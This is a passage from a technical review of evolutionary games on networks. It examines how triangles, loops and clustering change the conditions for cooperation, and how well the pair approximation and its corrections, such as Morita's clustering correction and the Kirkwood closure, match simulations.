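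They vary clustering more gradually with small-world networks. They start from a ring of 100 nodes with k = 4, redirect each link with a given probability, and average the exact threshold over 1,000 networks for each of 101 probabilities. The threshold rises under death-birth updating as redirection destroys triangles, but clustering has no notable effect under pairwise comparison. For death-birth updating, the formula for regular graphs predicts a similar rise, from 3.06 for the intact ring to 3.77 for a graph of the same size without triangles. Redirecting links also makes degrees unequal, so the loss of triangles may not account for the whole rise in the small-world networks.

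Wang and Su also simulated one small-world, one random and one scale-free network with similar average degrees, and the small-world network favored cooperation most. This is weak evidence that triangles affect cooperation, because half of that network's links had been redirected, leaving a clustering coefficient of only about 0.06, compared with about 0.04 for the random network. The small-world network's more equal degrees are a likelier explanation.

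Among all 12,111 connected graphs with three to eight nodes, the complete graphs are the only ones on which no value of r favours cooperation. In the donation game with death-birth updating, more than half of these graphs never favour it. Part of the difference arises because groups on these graphs have at most eight members, so a contributor's own share of the return exceeds the contribution whenever r exceeds 8, whereas donors in the donation game get none of their gift back.

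### When contributions do not simply add up

The results so far need only the ancestry of pairs, because each contribution adds the same amount however many others contribute. Li and colleagues also study games in which the first cooperator in a group adds b to the common pot, the second adds bδ, the third bδ², and so on. On a ring with k = 2, their threshold is

b/c > 18/(3δ² + 4δ + 3).

This is 1.8 in the linear case (δ = 1), 2.0 if later contributions are worth less (δ = 0.9) and 1.6 if they are worth more (δ = 1.1). With δ slightly above 1, the pair approximation predicts that a moderate number of neighbours is worst for cooperation.

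If δ = 0, the game becomes the volunteer's dilemma. One volunteer provides a benefit b to every group member, including itself, and further volunteers add nothing. Each volunteer loses c. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) analyse this game in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, using death-birth updating and weak selection.

In the model by Peña and colleagues, each player receives a payoff from only one game, the one they play with their own k neighbours. If players in the linear public goods game also received payoffs only from their own group, the threshold would be (k + 1)/2 on every large regular graph, with or without triangles. The clustering coefficient enters the standard model because players also belong to their neighbours' groups. Any effect of loops in Peña and colleagues' model must therefore come from the nonlinear payoffs.

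Let u_j be the payoff of a cooperator with j cooperating neighbours, and v_j that of a defector with j cooperating neighbours. A cooperator's fixation probability exceeds a defector's if

s₀(u₀ − v_k) + s₁(u₁ − v_(k−1)) + … + s_k(u_k − v₀) > 0.

The numbers s₀ to s_k are the structure coefficients. They depend on the graph and the update rule but not on the payoffs, and we can scale them to add up to 1. Each s_j is the weight of situations in which a player has j neighbours of its own kind, since a defector with k − j cooperating neighbours has j defecting ones. In a large well-mixed population all these weights are equal. For k = 3, they compare with the pair approximation as follows:

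| Neighbours of one's own kind | Well-mixed population | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% |

In the volunteer's dilemma, a cooperator always earns b − c. A defector earns b if at least one neighbour volunteers, and otherwise nothing. The condition reduces to s_k b > c, so only the last weight matters, and the threshold for b/c is 1/s_k. For k = 3 this is 4 in a well-mixed population and 3.2 in the pair approximation. The general formula from the pair approximation is

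b/c > k(k + 1)(k − 2) / [(k − 1)² − (k − 1)^(1−k)].

| k | Well-mixed population | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.46 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.72 |
| 8 | 9 | 8.82 |
| 10 | 11 | 10.86 |

The predicted advantage of the graph is 20% for k = 3 but only 4% for k = 6 and 2% for k = 8. The advantage is larger if the volunteers split the cost, in which case the threshold for k = 3 is 1.20 on the graph, compared with 2.08 in a well-mixed population.

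The pair approximation also predicts this advantage in other games. Peña and colleagues checked every degree from 3 to 100 and found that, in every game where players benefit from having more cooperating neighbours, it predicts that cooperation is easier on large regular graphs than in a well-mixed population.

### Simulations on rings and lattices

Peña and colleagues tested these predictions on random regular graphs, rings and lattices with 100 and 500 nodes, using a selection strength of 0.01 and ten million runs for each fixation probability. The pair approximation matched the simulations on all the random regular graphs. In *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, Su, Zhou and Wang (2018) obtain the same structure coefficients as a special case of a model with several kinds of links. Their simulations on random regular graphs also agree with the theory.

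On rings with k = 4 or more and on lattices, cooperation required a higher benefit than the pair approximation predicted. In the volunteer's dilemma without cost sharing, rings and lattices with k = 6 or more required a higher benefit than a well-mixed population. This contradicts the prediction that regular graphs always help cooperation, even though selection was weak and the update rule was the most favourable to cooperation. The predicted advantage at these degrees is only a few percent, so a modest error in s_k is enough to reverse it.

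Peña and colleagues attribute the mismatch to loops, which their derivation excludes, but do not identify a mechanism. The simulations support this explanation, since random regular graphs of the same size and degree showed no mismatch.

### Why loops can hurt volunteers

Part of the explanation follows from exact results. For death-birth updating, the general condition in Wang and Su, which holds for any form of payoffs, is that the cooperator must earn more than the defector on average over all contests between the two for the same site. In the volunteer's dilemma, the volunteer earns b − c more than its rival if all the rival's neighbours defect, and c less otherwise. If q is the probability that all the rival's neighbours defect, the condition is qb > c, so q is the structure coefficient s_k.

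For example, when k = 3 and a share p of the population volunteers, the pair approximation gives q = (1 − p/2)³/1.5. Comparing the fixation probabilities of the two strategies weights all values of p equally, so the average of q is 0.3125, or 1/3.2.

Triangles affect q directly. If the volunteer and its rival are neighbours, the rival is certain to have a volunteer next to it. On a large triangular lattice, two fifths of all pairs that compete for a site are neighbours. Neighbours are more often alike, so the proportion is lower among contests between a volunteer and a defector. Calculated from coalescence times, it is C(k − 1)/k, or one third. The volunteer is at a disadvantage in all contests with a neighbouring defector. To keep the threshold at the pair approximation's 6.72, all-defector neighbourhoods would have to be one and a half times as common in the other volunteer–defector contests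 as they are on a tree.

They may well be more common, because triangles also make defectors cluster more strongly. No proof shows which effect is larger. The simulations fit the conjecture that the first is larger on rings and lattices in general. Another conjecture is that four-cycles do similar harm on the square lattice, which has no triangles. Diagonal competitors there have two neighbours in common instead of one, so a volunteer is next to two of its rival's neighbours, which may have inherited its strategy.

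In two-player games, only the average number of neighbours of one's own kind matters, weighted by the structure coefficients. The exact condition for these games fixes this average at (k + 1)/2 on every large regular graph, so loops can change only how the weights are spread around it. Such a change doesn't affect a linear game, but it can affect the volunteer's dilemma, which depends entirely on the weight at one end.

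Triangles thus have opposite effects in the two games. In the standard public goods game, a common neighbour hosts one more group in which a contributor benefits its neighbours, and every extra contribution adds to the benefit. In the volunteer's dilemma, a second volunteer adds nothing, and a triangle lets that volunteer's rival benefit from the first volunteer.

The harm also occurs only when the strategies clearly differ. Peña and colleagues consider players who choose between two almost equal probabilities of volunteering. The payoffs are then nearly linear in the difference between the strategies, so a single structure coefficient, which depends only on N and k, is enough. In this case, a graph favours volunteering more than a well-mixed population does whenever N exceeds k + 1. This holds even for the rings and lattices where the simulations with pure volunteers and pure defectors showed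 the opposite.

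## Strong selection: when pairs are too little information

Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in the donation game, and in the pair approximation cooperators also die out in the prisoner's dilemma. Under strong selection, cooperators and defectors often coexist throughout a simulation run. The aim is then to predict the long-run share of cooperators, which the pair approximation can get badly wrong even on a graph with hardly any short cycles.

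The usual test case is the noisy prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperators earn 1 and defectors earn T from each cooperating neighbour, and players copy each other by pairwise comparison. At each noise level K, cooperators die out if T is above a critical value and coexist with defectors if it is below.

Cooperators can survive under strong selection because contests are so unequal. With k = 4, T = 1.05 and K = 0.3, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, while a defector whose only cooperating neighbour is that cooperator earns 1.05. If the defector compares payoffs with the cooperator, it copies the cooperator with a probability of more than 99%. A cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour earns 1 and is at a slight disadvantage against the same defector. Under weak selection, the outcome depends only on the average payoff difference over all such contests, which favours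 defectors. Strong selection also eliminates cooperators with few cooperating neighbours first, so the survivors are more clustered than local copying alone would make them.

### Two random graphs with four neighbours per player

Vukov and colleagues measured the critical T on the ordinary random regular graph with k = 4 and on their random graph of triangles. They averaged over 10,000 to a million updates per player. They used the largest populations, up to 4 million players, and the longest runs near the critical T, where the share of cooperators fluctuates strongly.

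On the ordinary random graph, the critical T is highest at K ≈ 0.37 and falls to 1 as the noise in copying approaches zero or becomes very large. On the graph of triangles, the critical T is highest when there is almost no noise and falls steadily as noise increases, so triangles greatly help cooperation at low noise. Above K ≈ 0.4, however, the ordinary random graph supports cooperation at higher temptations than the graph of triangles.

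The fall to 1 at high noise agrees with the theory for weak selection. The low-noise limit is where the approximations run into trouble.

### Why pairs fail on a tree

Szabó and colleagues applied the pair approximation to the square lattice (k = 4) and found that the critical T rises to 2 as noise disappears. Degree is the only property of the graph in the pair equations, so they give the same value for the random regular graph with k = 4. In simulations on both graphs, the critical T falls to 1 instead.

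We can see where the 2 comes from by following a few cooperators among many defectors, with no noise. A defector next to a cooperator usually has no other cooperating neighbour and earns T. If T is between 1 and 2, the cooperator wins the contest when at least two of its other three neighbours cooperate. The closure treats these three as independent, each cooperating with probability q(C|C). Solving the pair equations for rare cooperators shows that q(C|C) settles at about 0.60 if it starts above 0.15. The cooperator then wins 65% of contests, and cooperators spread. If T is above 2, the cooperator wins only when all three cooperate. q(C|C) then cannot settle at any positive value, and the cooperators die out.

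On a real tree, the same cooperators die out for every T between 1 and 2. In a connected group of cooperators surrounded by defectors, a member with at least two cooperating neighbours can convert a defector, but this recruit has only one cooperating neighbour, the player it copied. It earns 1 while the defectors around it earn T, so it cannot convert anyone and soon turns back into a defector unless another of its neighbours starts cooperating. On a tree none can, because its other neighbours are all defectors who could copy cooperation only from the recruit. The group can therefore never grow beyond the immediate neighbours of its original members. Eventually, so many recruits happen to revert at once that the original members at the edge also have too few cooperating neighbours to resist defection, and the group shrinks until it disappears.

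The pair approximation misses this because it does not distinguish recruits from established cooperators. It assigns every cooperator next to a defector the same 60% chance for each of its other neighbours, but for a recruit the true chance is zero. The error comes from dependence between the neighbours' strategies, not from cycles, since the graph satisfies the assumption of no short cycles.

Noise lets recruits convert defectors, who sometimes copy them by mistake. With T = 1.05, a defector who looks at a recruit copies it with probability 46% at K = 0.3 and 0.7% at K = 0.01. Vukov and colleagues likewise attribute cooperation on the ordinary random graph to occasional irrational copying, which lets a tree of cooperators grow.

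### Cluster approximations

Physicists deal with such errors by following larger groups of players. A cluster approximation tracks the probability of every pattern of strategies on a small piece of the graph. The mean-field approximation uses a cluster of one player and the pair approximation a cluster of two.

Szabó and Fáth explain the procedure for lattices, which starts with a list of every copying event that can change the pattern on the cluster. The probability of each event depends on players outside the cluster, because they affect payoffs. With k = 4, a contest between two neighbours involves their six other neighbours, so even the pair approximation needs the probabilities of patterns on eight sites. It obtains them by multiplying the frequency of the central pair by six conditional probabilities, one for each outer neighbour. On a square lattice some of these outer neighbours are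 linked to each other, and the product does not account for those links.

Larger clusters overlap in more than one site. A block of two rows and three columns, for example, consists of two squares that share the middle column. Its probability is approximately

p(left square) × p(right square) / p(middle column).

This has the same form as the pair closure, with squares in place of pairs and a pair in place of the single player in the middle. The resulting equations are usually too long to write out, so a computer generates and solves them. A cluster of n players has 2^n patterns, or 512 for a three-by-three block and 2,048 for eleven players, although symmetry reduces the number of separate variables. For some ways of combining squares, the probabilities on the larger area do not add up to 1, though Szabó and Fáth say this generally causes no difficulty.

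On the ordinary random graph, Vukov and colleagues tried clusters of two, five, eight and eleven sites. The two-site cluster gives the pair approximation, and the larger clusters contain one, two or three players in a row together with all their neighbours. The five-site and eight-site approximations become accurate at high noise, but like the pair approximation they wrongly predict that cooperators survive as noise approaches zero. The eight-site approximation does better than the five-site one. Only the eleven-site approximation predicts that cooperators disappear in this limit, as they do in the simulations.

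Much smaller clusters are enough on graphs with more loops. On the square lattice, Szabó and colleagues found that a two-by-two block gives the correct critical T of 1 at zero noise. On the random graph of triangles, a five-site cluster matched the simulations very well at all noise levels. Vukov and colleagues take the slow improvement on the most tree-like graph as a sign that long-range correlations, the absence of loops, or both are important at low noise.

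An approximation that is correct in the low-noise limit can still be inaccurate at other noise levels. On the square lattice at K = 0.4, the critical T is 1.0728 in simulations, and a three-by-three block approximation comes close at 1.0661. A two-by-two block predicts that the share of cooperators drops suddenly to zero, but in simulations it declines continuously.

The shape of this decline also depends on the graph. On two-dimensional lattices, the share of cooperators near the critical T is proportional to the 0.58 power of the distance from it. The contact process has the same exponent when an infection dies out. Szabó and Fáth point out that no approximation based on clusters of finite size reproduces this exponent. On the random regular graph the decline is linear, as in mean-field theories, so a cluster approximation can at least reproduce the form of the decline there.

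### How triangles let cooperation spread

Suppose each player on a graph belongs to two triangles, and the three members of one triangle cooperate while everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2. Call one of them Ann, and let Bob and Cem be the two defectors in her other triangle. Bob and Cem each earn T from Ann. If T is below 2 and noise is very low, Bob copies Ann whenever he compares his payoff with hers.

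Bob now has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, so he is as vulnerable as a recruit on a tree. But his cooperation raises Ann's payoff to 3. Cem now exploits both Ann and Bob and earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, this is less than Ann's 3, so Cem also copies Ann when he looks at her. All three members of the triangle then cooperate, so each has at least two cooperating neighbours.

Bob may return to defection before this happens. He has three defecting neighbours who all earn more than he does, while Cem must look at Ann in particular, so Cem changes first in only one case out of four. A failed attempt does not harm the original triplet, whose members still earn more than the defectors next to them and can keep trying. Once an attempt succeeds, the new triplet can spread in the same way.

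Vukov and colleagues proposed this mechanism to explain their simulations, and it also accounts for the limit at T = 3/2. Above that value, Cem earns more than Ann once Bob has joined, so he defects and can convert her.

Longer loops interfere with the growth. As triplets spread, they form branches. If two branches reach the same defector from different sides, this defector exploits a cooperator in each and earns 2T, while a cooperator at the tip of a branch earns only 2. The defector blocks both branches and can push them back. Branches from the same triplet soon meet again on the kagome lattice, where triangles surround hexagons, but almost never on the random graph of triangles. Branches from different triplets still meet there, which is why defectors survive as well.

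### Five graphs with the same degree

Szabó and colleagues had earlier simulated the square lattice, the kagome lattice and a lattice of four-player cliques, in which each player is linked to the other three members of its clique and to one player outside it. The next table combines their results with those for the random graphs. All five graphs have k = 4.

| Graph | C | Critical T as noise disappears | Noise at which critical T is highest |
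|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular graph | close to 0 | 1 | K ≈ 0.37 |
| Square lattice | 0 | 1 | K ≈ 0.32 |
| Lattice of four-player cliques | 1/2 | 1 | close to the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | 3/2 | lowest noise |
| Random graph of triangles | 1/3 | about 3/2 | lowest noise |

The clustering coefficient C does not predict the critical T. The lattice of cliques has the highest C of the five graphs, but its critical T is almost the same as that of the square lattice, which has no triangles. This is probably because no triangles connect different cliques. A clique of cooperators can convert a neighbour outside the clique, but the new cooperator then has three defecting neighbours who earn more than it does, just as it would on a tree.

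Longer loops lower the critical T whether or not the graph has triangles, as the earlier comparison of lattices with random graphs showed. This is why the five-site cluster approximation overestimates cooperation on the kagome lattice, even though it describes the random graph of triangles well.

*Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2009) supports the value for the kagome lattice. In its simulations at K = 0.01, cooperators vanished at T ≈ 1.5. Many of the cooperators that survived at lower T formed isolated groups of five, which are stable only if T is below 3/2 and no other cooperator is nearby.

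Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives at zero noise only if overlapping triangles connect a large part of the whole graph. Further simulations fit this idea on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with diagonals, where the triangles are connected and cooperators survive at low noise. Cooperators die out on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles. A ring with k = 4 is an exception, because its triangles overlap all the way round, but its critical T also falls to 1 in preliminary simulations that Szabó and Fáth describe.

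The body-centred cubic lattice, with eight neighbours per site, has no triangles, because the corners of each cube are linked only to the centres of cubes. Szabó and colleagues count it among the graphs with connected triangles, so it is doubtful as a supporting example. If cooperators do survive there, as the preliminary results suggest, connected triangles are not strictly necessary for cooperation to survive at zero noise.

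### The snowdrift game on lattices

In the snowdrift game, clusters can both help and hurt cooperation. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) describes the version that Hauert and Doebeli simulated in 2004. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns 2 − T. With T between 1 and 2, a player does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's strategy. An unstructured population settles at a cooperator share of 2 − T.

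Hauert and Doebeli placed players on a square lattice with eight neighbours each. A player copied a random neighbour only if that neighbour had earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The lattice raised cooperation above 2 − T when T was low, but lowered it when T was medium or high. This was surprising because lattices were known to help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, which is less favourable to them than the snowdrift game.

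Hauert and Doebeli's explanation was that the snowdrift game's payoffs prevent clusters of cooperators from forming and growing. As *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011) summarizes it, cooperators survive in large, compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma but form only small, thread-like ones in the snowdrift game. Each cooperator in a thread has many defecting neighbours, as one would expect when players do better by differing from those around them.

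An earlier study by Killingback and Doebeli found that space promotes cooperation in an equivalent game where players always copied their best neighbour. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reports that under both update rules the lattice helps cooperators at low T and harms them at high T, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

The pair approximation gets this pattern roughly right. With weak selection and pairwise comparison, the added term H from the replicator equation on graphs is (3 − 2T)/(k − 2), so the graph helps cooperation when T is below 1.5 and harms it when T is above 1.5. In *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009) simulated 10,000 players on a ring with k = 4, using the same copying rule as Hauert and Doebeli. The ring helped cooperation only up to about T = 1.3. The difference could come from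 the ring's many triangles or from the copying rule, under which nobody copies a neighbour who earns less, but this comparison cannot separate the two.

Roca and colleagues raise a similar objection to many studies of lattices. If we compare a lattice with an unstructured population, we cannot tell whether an effect comes from the arrangement of the links or from having a few fixed neighbours. They therefore also compare each lattice with a random regular graph of the same degree. In *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient*, Morita (2015) compared the pair approximation with simulations of the snowdrift game under four update rules, and concluded that the general claim that lattices enhance cooperation is misleading.

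### Public goods games at low noise

In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) tested whether triangles have the same effect when players interact in groups. In their public goods game, each contribution is 1, players add up their payoffs from all their groups, and they copy strategies by pairwise comparison. On lattices with sides of 400 to 1,600 players, they looked for the lowest r at which cooperators survive.

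In the first case, each pair of neighbours forms a group of two. This is a donation game with b = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2, since a cooperator gets back half of its multiplied contribution. On the square and honeycomb lattices, cooperators survived at the lowest r when noise was moderate. As noise approached zero or became very large, the required r rose to 2, where c = 0. The prisoner's dilemma shows the same pattern on graphs without triangles.

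Each player then formed a group with all its neighbours, making groups of five on the square lattice and four on the honeycomb lattice. The required r now fell steadily as noise decreased, just as the critical T rises on graphs with connected triangles. A random regular graph with k = 4 showed the same change. On the triangular lattice, which already has connected triangles, low noise was best for cooperation with groups of two and with groups of seven.

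Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to indirect links. Two neighbours of the same player share a group even if they are not linked, so the game effectively connects them, as if the graph had triangles. The results for four kinds of graph fit this explanation, although the simulations do not test it separately.

This is almost the reverse of what happens under weak selection with death-birth updating, where triangles change the threshold on regular graphs in the public goods game but not in the donation game. In group games, however, the graphs are similar only in their response to noise, and the required r still differs between them.

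### Simulations from 2026

The pair approximation does much better in Betz and colleagues' model of rich and depleted links (November 2026), even though selection is strong. With probability ω, a time step updates the state of a random player's links; otherwise, a player may copy a neighbour.

Betz and colleagues ran simulations on random regular graphs with k = 10 and k = 4 and on a square lattice, each with 10,000 players. With ω = 0.7, the pair approximation correctly predicted the outcomes that the mean-field equations had missed on both random graphs. For k = 4, however, the simulated population moved towards its intermediate level of cooperation more slowly than predicted.

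The pair approximation makes the same prediction for the square lattice and the random graph with k = 4, so comparing the two directly tests the effect of loops. At ω = 0.7, simulations on the lattice agreed less well with the prediction than those on the random graph. Betz and colleagues attribute this to the lattice's many short loops and to correlations beyond nearest neighbours.

The pair approximation also captured most of the changes over time. When links change slowly (ω = 0.05), the mean-field equations predict endless swings between almost full cooperation and almost full defection. For k = 4, the pair approximation instead predicts swings that die down until about 57% cooperate, and simulations on the random graph and the square lattice agreed closely. For k = 10, it predicts endless swings, but the swings in the simulations faded, although their period was similar.

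These results are consistent with the failures at low noise. In this model, links become rich when cooperation is widespread, which favours defectors, and depleted when defection is widespread, which favours cooperators. On sparse graphs this feedback keeps both strategies common, whereas the pair approximation fails most clearly when cooperators are rare and their survival depends on the exact shape of small groups.

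Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, examined such small groups in Nowak and May's original model, where all players simultaneously copy their best neighbour. The study compared a square lattice with eight neighbours and a random regular graph with k = 8, each with 10,000 players. The next table gives the average share of cooperators after about 100 rounds, based on 1,000 runs from random starting patterns for each value of T.

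| Temptation T | Square lattice with diagonals | Random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | high | 19% |
| 1.60 | 43% | about 0.1% |
| 1.65 | 21% | about 0.1% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | about 0.1% |

Over most of this range the lattice has far more cooperators. This need not contradict Vukov and colleagues' finding that longer loops harm cooperation, because the lattice also has connected triangles and the random graph has almost none, so the comparison combines the effects of loops and triangles. The lattice's higher cooperation fits the earlier result that connected triangles help most when there is no noise. The values just below T = 5/3 are not final, because many groups on the lattice were still growing when the runs ended.

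At high temptation, only a few shapes of cooperator cluster survive. On the lattice, these are rectangles of at least three by three cooperators. The central player of a three-by-three block earns 8, those along the sides 5 and those at the corners 3, while the best-placed defector outside earns 3T. The block therefore grows if T is below 5/3 and keeps its size up to 8/3, as long as no other cooperators are nearby. On the random graph, most surviving clusters are stars, with either one cooperator at the centre who has eight cooperating neighbours, or two linked cooperators who have fourteen others between them. The outer members of a star earn 1, but they always copy the centre, which earns 8.

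Segovia-Martin finds that cooperation collapses well before these shapes become unstable, because they are hard to form. Stray cooperators raise the payoffs of nearby defectors, who then stop incomplete blocks and stars from filling up.

Pair frequencies contain almost no information about such shapes. If the only cooperators on the random graph form stars of nine, two ninths of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate on average. The pair closure then gives a cooperator eight cooperating neighbours with probability (2/9)⁸, or about six in a million, but the true share is one in nine. For three-by-three blocks on the lattice, the closure gives 0.9%, and the true share is again one in nine. The factor by which the closure underestimates the share is over a thousand times larger on the random graph, even though that graph has hardly any short cycles.

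## Corrections for clustering and methods beyond pairs

Most improvements to the pair approximation account for either short cycles or the dependence between neighbours that arises even without them. Some keep the two pair variables and change the closure to allow for triangles, while others track whole neighbourhoods or individual nodes.

### A closure for triangles

For three players in a row, the pair closure multiplies the frequencies of the two linked pairs and divides by the frequency of the middle player. In a triangle all three pairs are linked, so the natural counterpart is

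p(XYZ) = p(XY) p(YZ) p(XZ) / [p(X) p(Y) p(Z)].

Physicists call this the Kirkwood superposition, after John Kirkwood, who introduced it in the 1930s to describe liquids. *Mean-field models of dynamics on networks via moment closure* (2021) credits the epidemiologist Matt Keeling with first using it on networks. Researchers often combine the two closures. *A pair-based approximation for simplicial contagion* (2023), for example, weights triangles by the clustering coefficient C and open triples by 1 − C.

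Unlike the closure for rows, the Kirkwood formula generally gives probabilities that don't sum to 1. Suppose half the players use strategy A and the correlation between neighbours, r = q(A|A) − q(A|B), is 1/3. Then p(AA) = 1/3 and p(AB) = 1/6. The formula gives a frequency of 8/27 to each of the triangles AAA and BBB and 2/27 to each of the six mixed arrangements, which adds up to 28/27. With two strategies the sum is always 1 + r³, whatever the share of A-players, so it equals 1 only if neighbours are independent. *A principled closure framework for higher-order SIS epidemic models on networks* (2026) also notes that only independence guarantees a correct total.

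Even a 4% excess can matter, because it can fall almost entirely on one pattern. The formula gives all-A triangles a frequency of q(A|A)³, however rare A-players are. If A-players make up 1% of the population and r = 1/3, then q(A|A) = 34%, and almost 4% of all triangles would be all-A. This is impossible if every player belongs to the same number of triangles.

According to Morita, van Baalen's *Pair Approximations for Different Spatial Geometries* normalises the frequencies of all kinds of triangle together. The simplest way to do this is to divide each frequency by the sum, which makes them add up to one but still leaves too many matching pairs in the triangles.

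Pellis, House and Keeling (2015), in *Exact and approximate moment closures for non-Markovian network epidemics*, examine a more thorough repair that Rogers had proposed. It uses the distribution with the highest entropy among those with the correct pair frequencies, so that it adds as little information as possible beyond the pairs. For triangles, this distribution has no explicit formula and must be computed numerically. In their tests on small networks, the method was more accurate overall than the Kirkwood formula, though not in every situation. The next table applies all three versions to the example with r = 1/3.

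| | Kirkwood | Kirkwood divided by its sum | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle AAA | 29.6% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Each mixed arrangement | 7.4% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| All eight arrangements | 103.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Resulting share of AA pairs (correct value 33.3%) | 37.0% | 35.7% | 33.3% |

### Morita's correction

Strategies change only on links between an A-player and a B-player, so Morita needs to know only who the third member is when a triangle already contains one of each. As before, let X = q(A|A) and Y = q(B|B). The Kirkwood formula gives

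p(AAB) : p(ABB) = X : Y.

Morita therefore makes the third player an A-player with probability X/(X + Y) and a B-player with probability Y/(X + Y), which add up to 1. If we instead divide all eight frequencies by their sum, as in the table, each probability is 43%, so they add up to only 86%.

Now take an A-player next to a B-player. Each of the A-player's other neighbours is also linked to the B-player with probability C. On average, such a neighbour is an A-player with probability

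X′ = (1 − C)X + C X/(X + Y).

The corresponding probability for the B-player's other neighbours being B-players is

Y′ = (1 − C)Y + C Y/(X + Y).

Morita puts X′ and Y′ in place of X and Y in the two equilibrium equations from the mean-field section. Without movement, the equation for pairs becomes X′ + Y′ = 1 + 1/(k − 1). The two triangle terms add up to C, so

(1 − C)(X + Y) + C = 1 + 1/(k − 1),

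and therefore

X + Y = 1 + 1/[(1 − C)(k − 1)].

This is the equation for a graph without triangles whose degree k′ satisfies k′ − 1 = (1 − C)(k − 1), or

k′ = k − C(k − 1).

The second equation balances the payoffs:

(a − b)X′ + (c − d)Y′ = (c − b)k/(k − 1).

X′ and Y′ are X and Y multiplied by the same factor, (X′ + Y′)/(X + Y). Dividing by this factor turns k/(k − 1) into k′/(k′ − 1), so this equation also keeps its form with k′ in place of k. In Morita's approximation, clustering therefore has exactly the same effect as having fewer neighbours. The effective number k′ counts the player at the other end of a link plus the neighbours that the two do not share.

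We can check the clustering part of this result against the ancestry calculation for the infinite graph in which every player belongs to two triangles. There k = 4 and C = 1/3, so k′ = 3 and Morita's correlation is r = 1/(k′ − 1) = 1/2, which matches the exact value without selection. The two calculations also agree, giving r = 1/(k − s + 1), if each player belongs to several cliques of s players each and the graph has no other cycles.

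### What the correction predicts

In the coexistence game with a = 0.7, b = 0.4, c = 1 and d = 0, an unstructured population settles at a share of p₀ = 4/7 A-players, or about 57%. Morita's equations without movement can be written as

share of A = 1/2 + [k′/(k′ − 2)](p₀ − 1/2).

The graph multiplies the share's distance from one half by k′/(k′ − 2). For k = 4, the factor is 2 and the share is 0.64 without triangles, while clustering of C = 1/3 raises the factor to 3 and the share to 0.71.

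Triangles do not always help A. If b = 0.2 instead of 0.4, the unstructured population settles at 40% A-players, and triangles lower that share further.

| Clustering coefficient C | Effective degree k′ | Share of A if b = 0.4 | Share of A if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 2.33 | 1 | below 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | undefined | undefined |

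Morita tested the correction in simulations with 10,000 players, k = 4 and a selection strength of w = 0.5. To create triangles without changing any player's degree, the program picked two random links and swapped their ends, but kept the change only if the graph stayed connected and C increased. The predictions agreed well with the simulations except at high C. Morita suggests the deviation comes from cycles longer than three, which the correction ignores.

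This explanation is plausible because, with k = 4, high clustering requires cycles longer than triangles. If no triangles share a link, at most two of the six pairs among a player's four neighbours can be linked, which gives C = 1/3. For C to be higher, some triangles must share a link, and two triangles that share a link contain a cycle of length four.

The formula breaks down as k′ approaches 2. In the example with b = 0.4, the predicted share reaches 100% at C = 5/9 and exceeds it at higher C, which we can only read as a prediction that A takes over. At k′ = 2 the correlation r reaches 1, so there would be no links between unlike players. Below 2, r would have to exceed 1. Real graphs can have k′ below 2. Suppose groups of five players form a long chain, and all members of a group are linked to each other except for one pair, whose two players each have a link to a neighbouring group instead.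 Every player then has four neighbours and C = 0.7, so k′ = 1.9.

### Why this agrees with the exact threshold

Morita's result does not contradict the exact finding that triangles leave the threshold for cooperation on regular graphs unchanged, because the two cover different settings. The exact finding is about whether very weak selection raises or lowers fixation probabilities in the donation game. Morita studies birth-death updating with fairly strong selection, and measures long-run shares in a game where both strategies persist.

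The difference between the games is enough to explain the contrast. If we put the donation game into Morita's payoff equation, with b and c now the benefit and cost, a cooperator's advantage over a neighbouring defector is, per game,

−c − b + b(1 − 1/k)(X′ + Y′) = −c.

The sum X′ + Y′ is k/(k − 1) with or without triangles, so C disappears and cooperators always decline, as in the exact theory. In the coexistence game, X′ and Y′ have different weights, 0.3 and 1, so the result depends on how the sum is divided between X′ and Y′. In general, the weights are equal only if a + d = b + c. The predicted equilibrium does not depend on the selection strength w, although the derivation neglects small terms that grow with w.

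Even in the coexistence game, triangles do not change which strategy is in the majority. In Morita's formula, the frequency of A exceeds one half whenever a + b > c + d, for any k′ above 2. This fits the earlier exact result that comparing the fixation probabilities of two strategies requires only the ancestry of pairs.

Replacing k with k′ in the rule b/c > k would be a mistake. On the infinite graph of triangles with k = 4, this would lower the threshold to 3, but the exact threshold under death-birth updating is still 4.

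### Players who respond instead of copying

*Network games with local correlation and clustering* (Lamberson, 2025) applies a similar correction to players who do not copy anyone. In each step, one random player switches to the strategy with the highest payoff against its neighbours' current strategies. Strategies therefore have no ancestry to trace, which makes an approximation more useful here than in copying models.

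In one example, each player has ten neighbours and provides a public good only if at most four of them do. Without triangles, the pair equations predict that 47% of players become providers, but that only 23% of a provider's neighbours are also providers. Neighbours therefore tend to differ, whereas copying makes them alike. The mean-field approximation predicts almost the same share of providers, 46.5%, but it also predicts that more than half of them have over four providers as neighbours and would do better to stop. The pair approximation predicts this for only 6% of providers.

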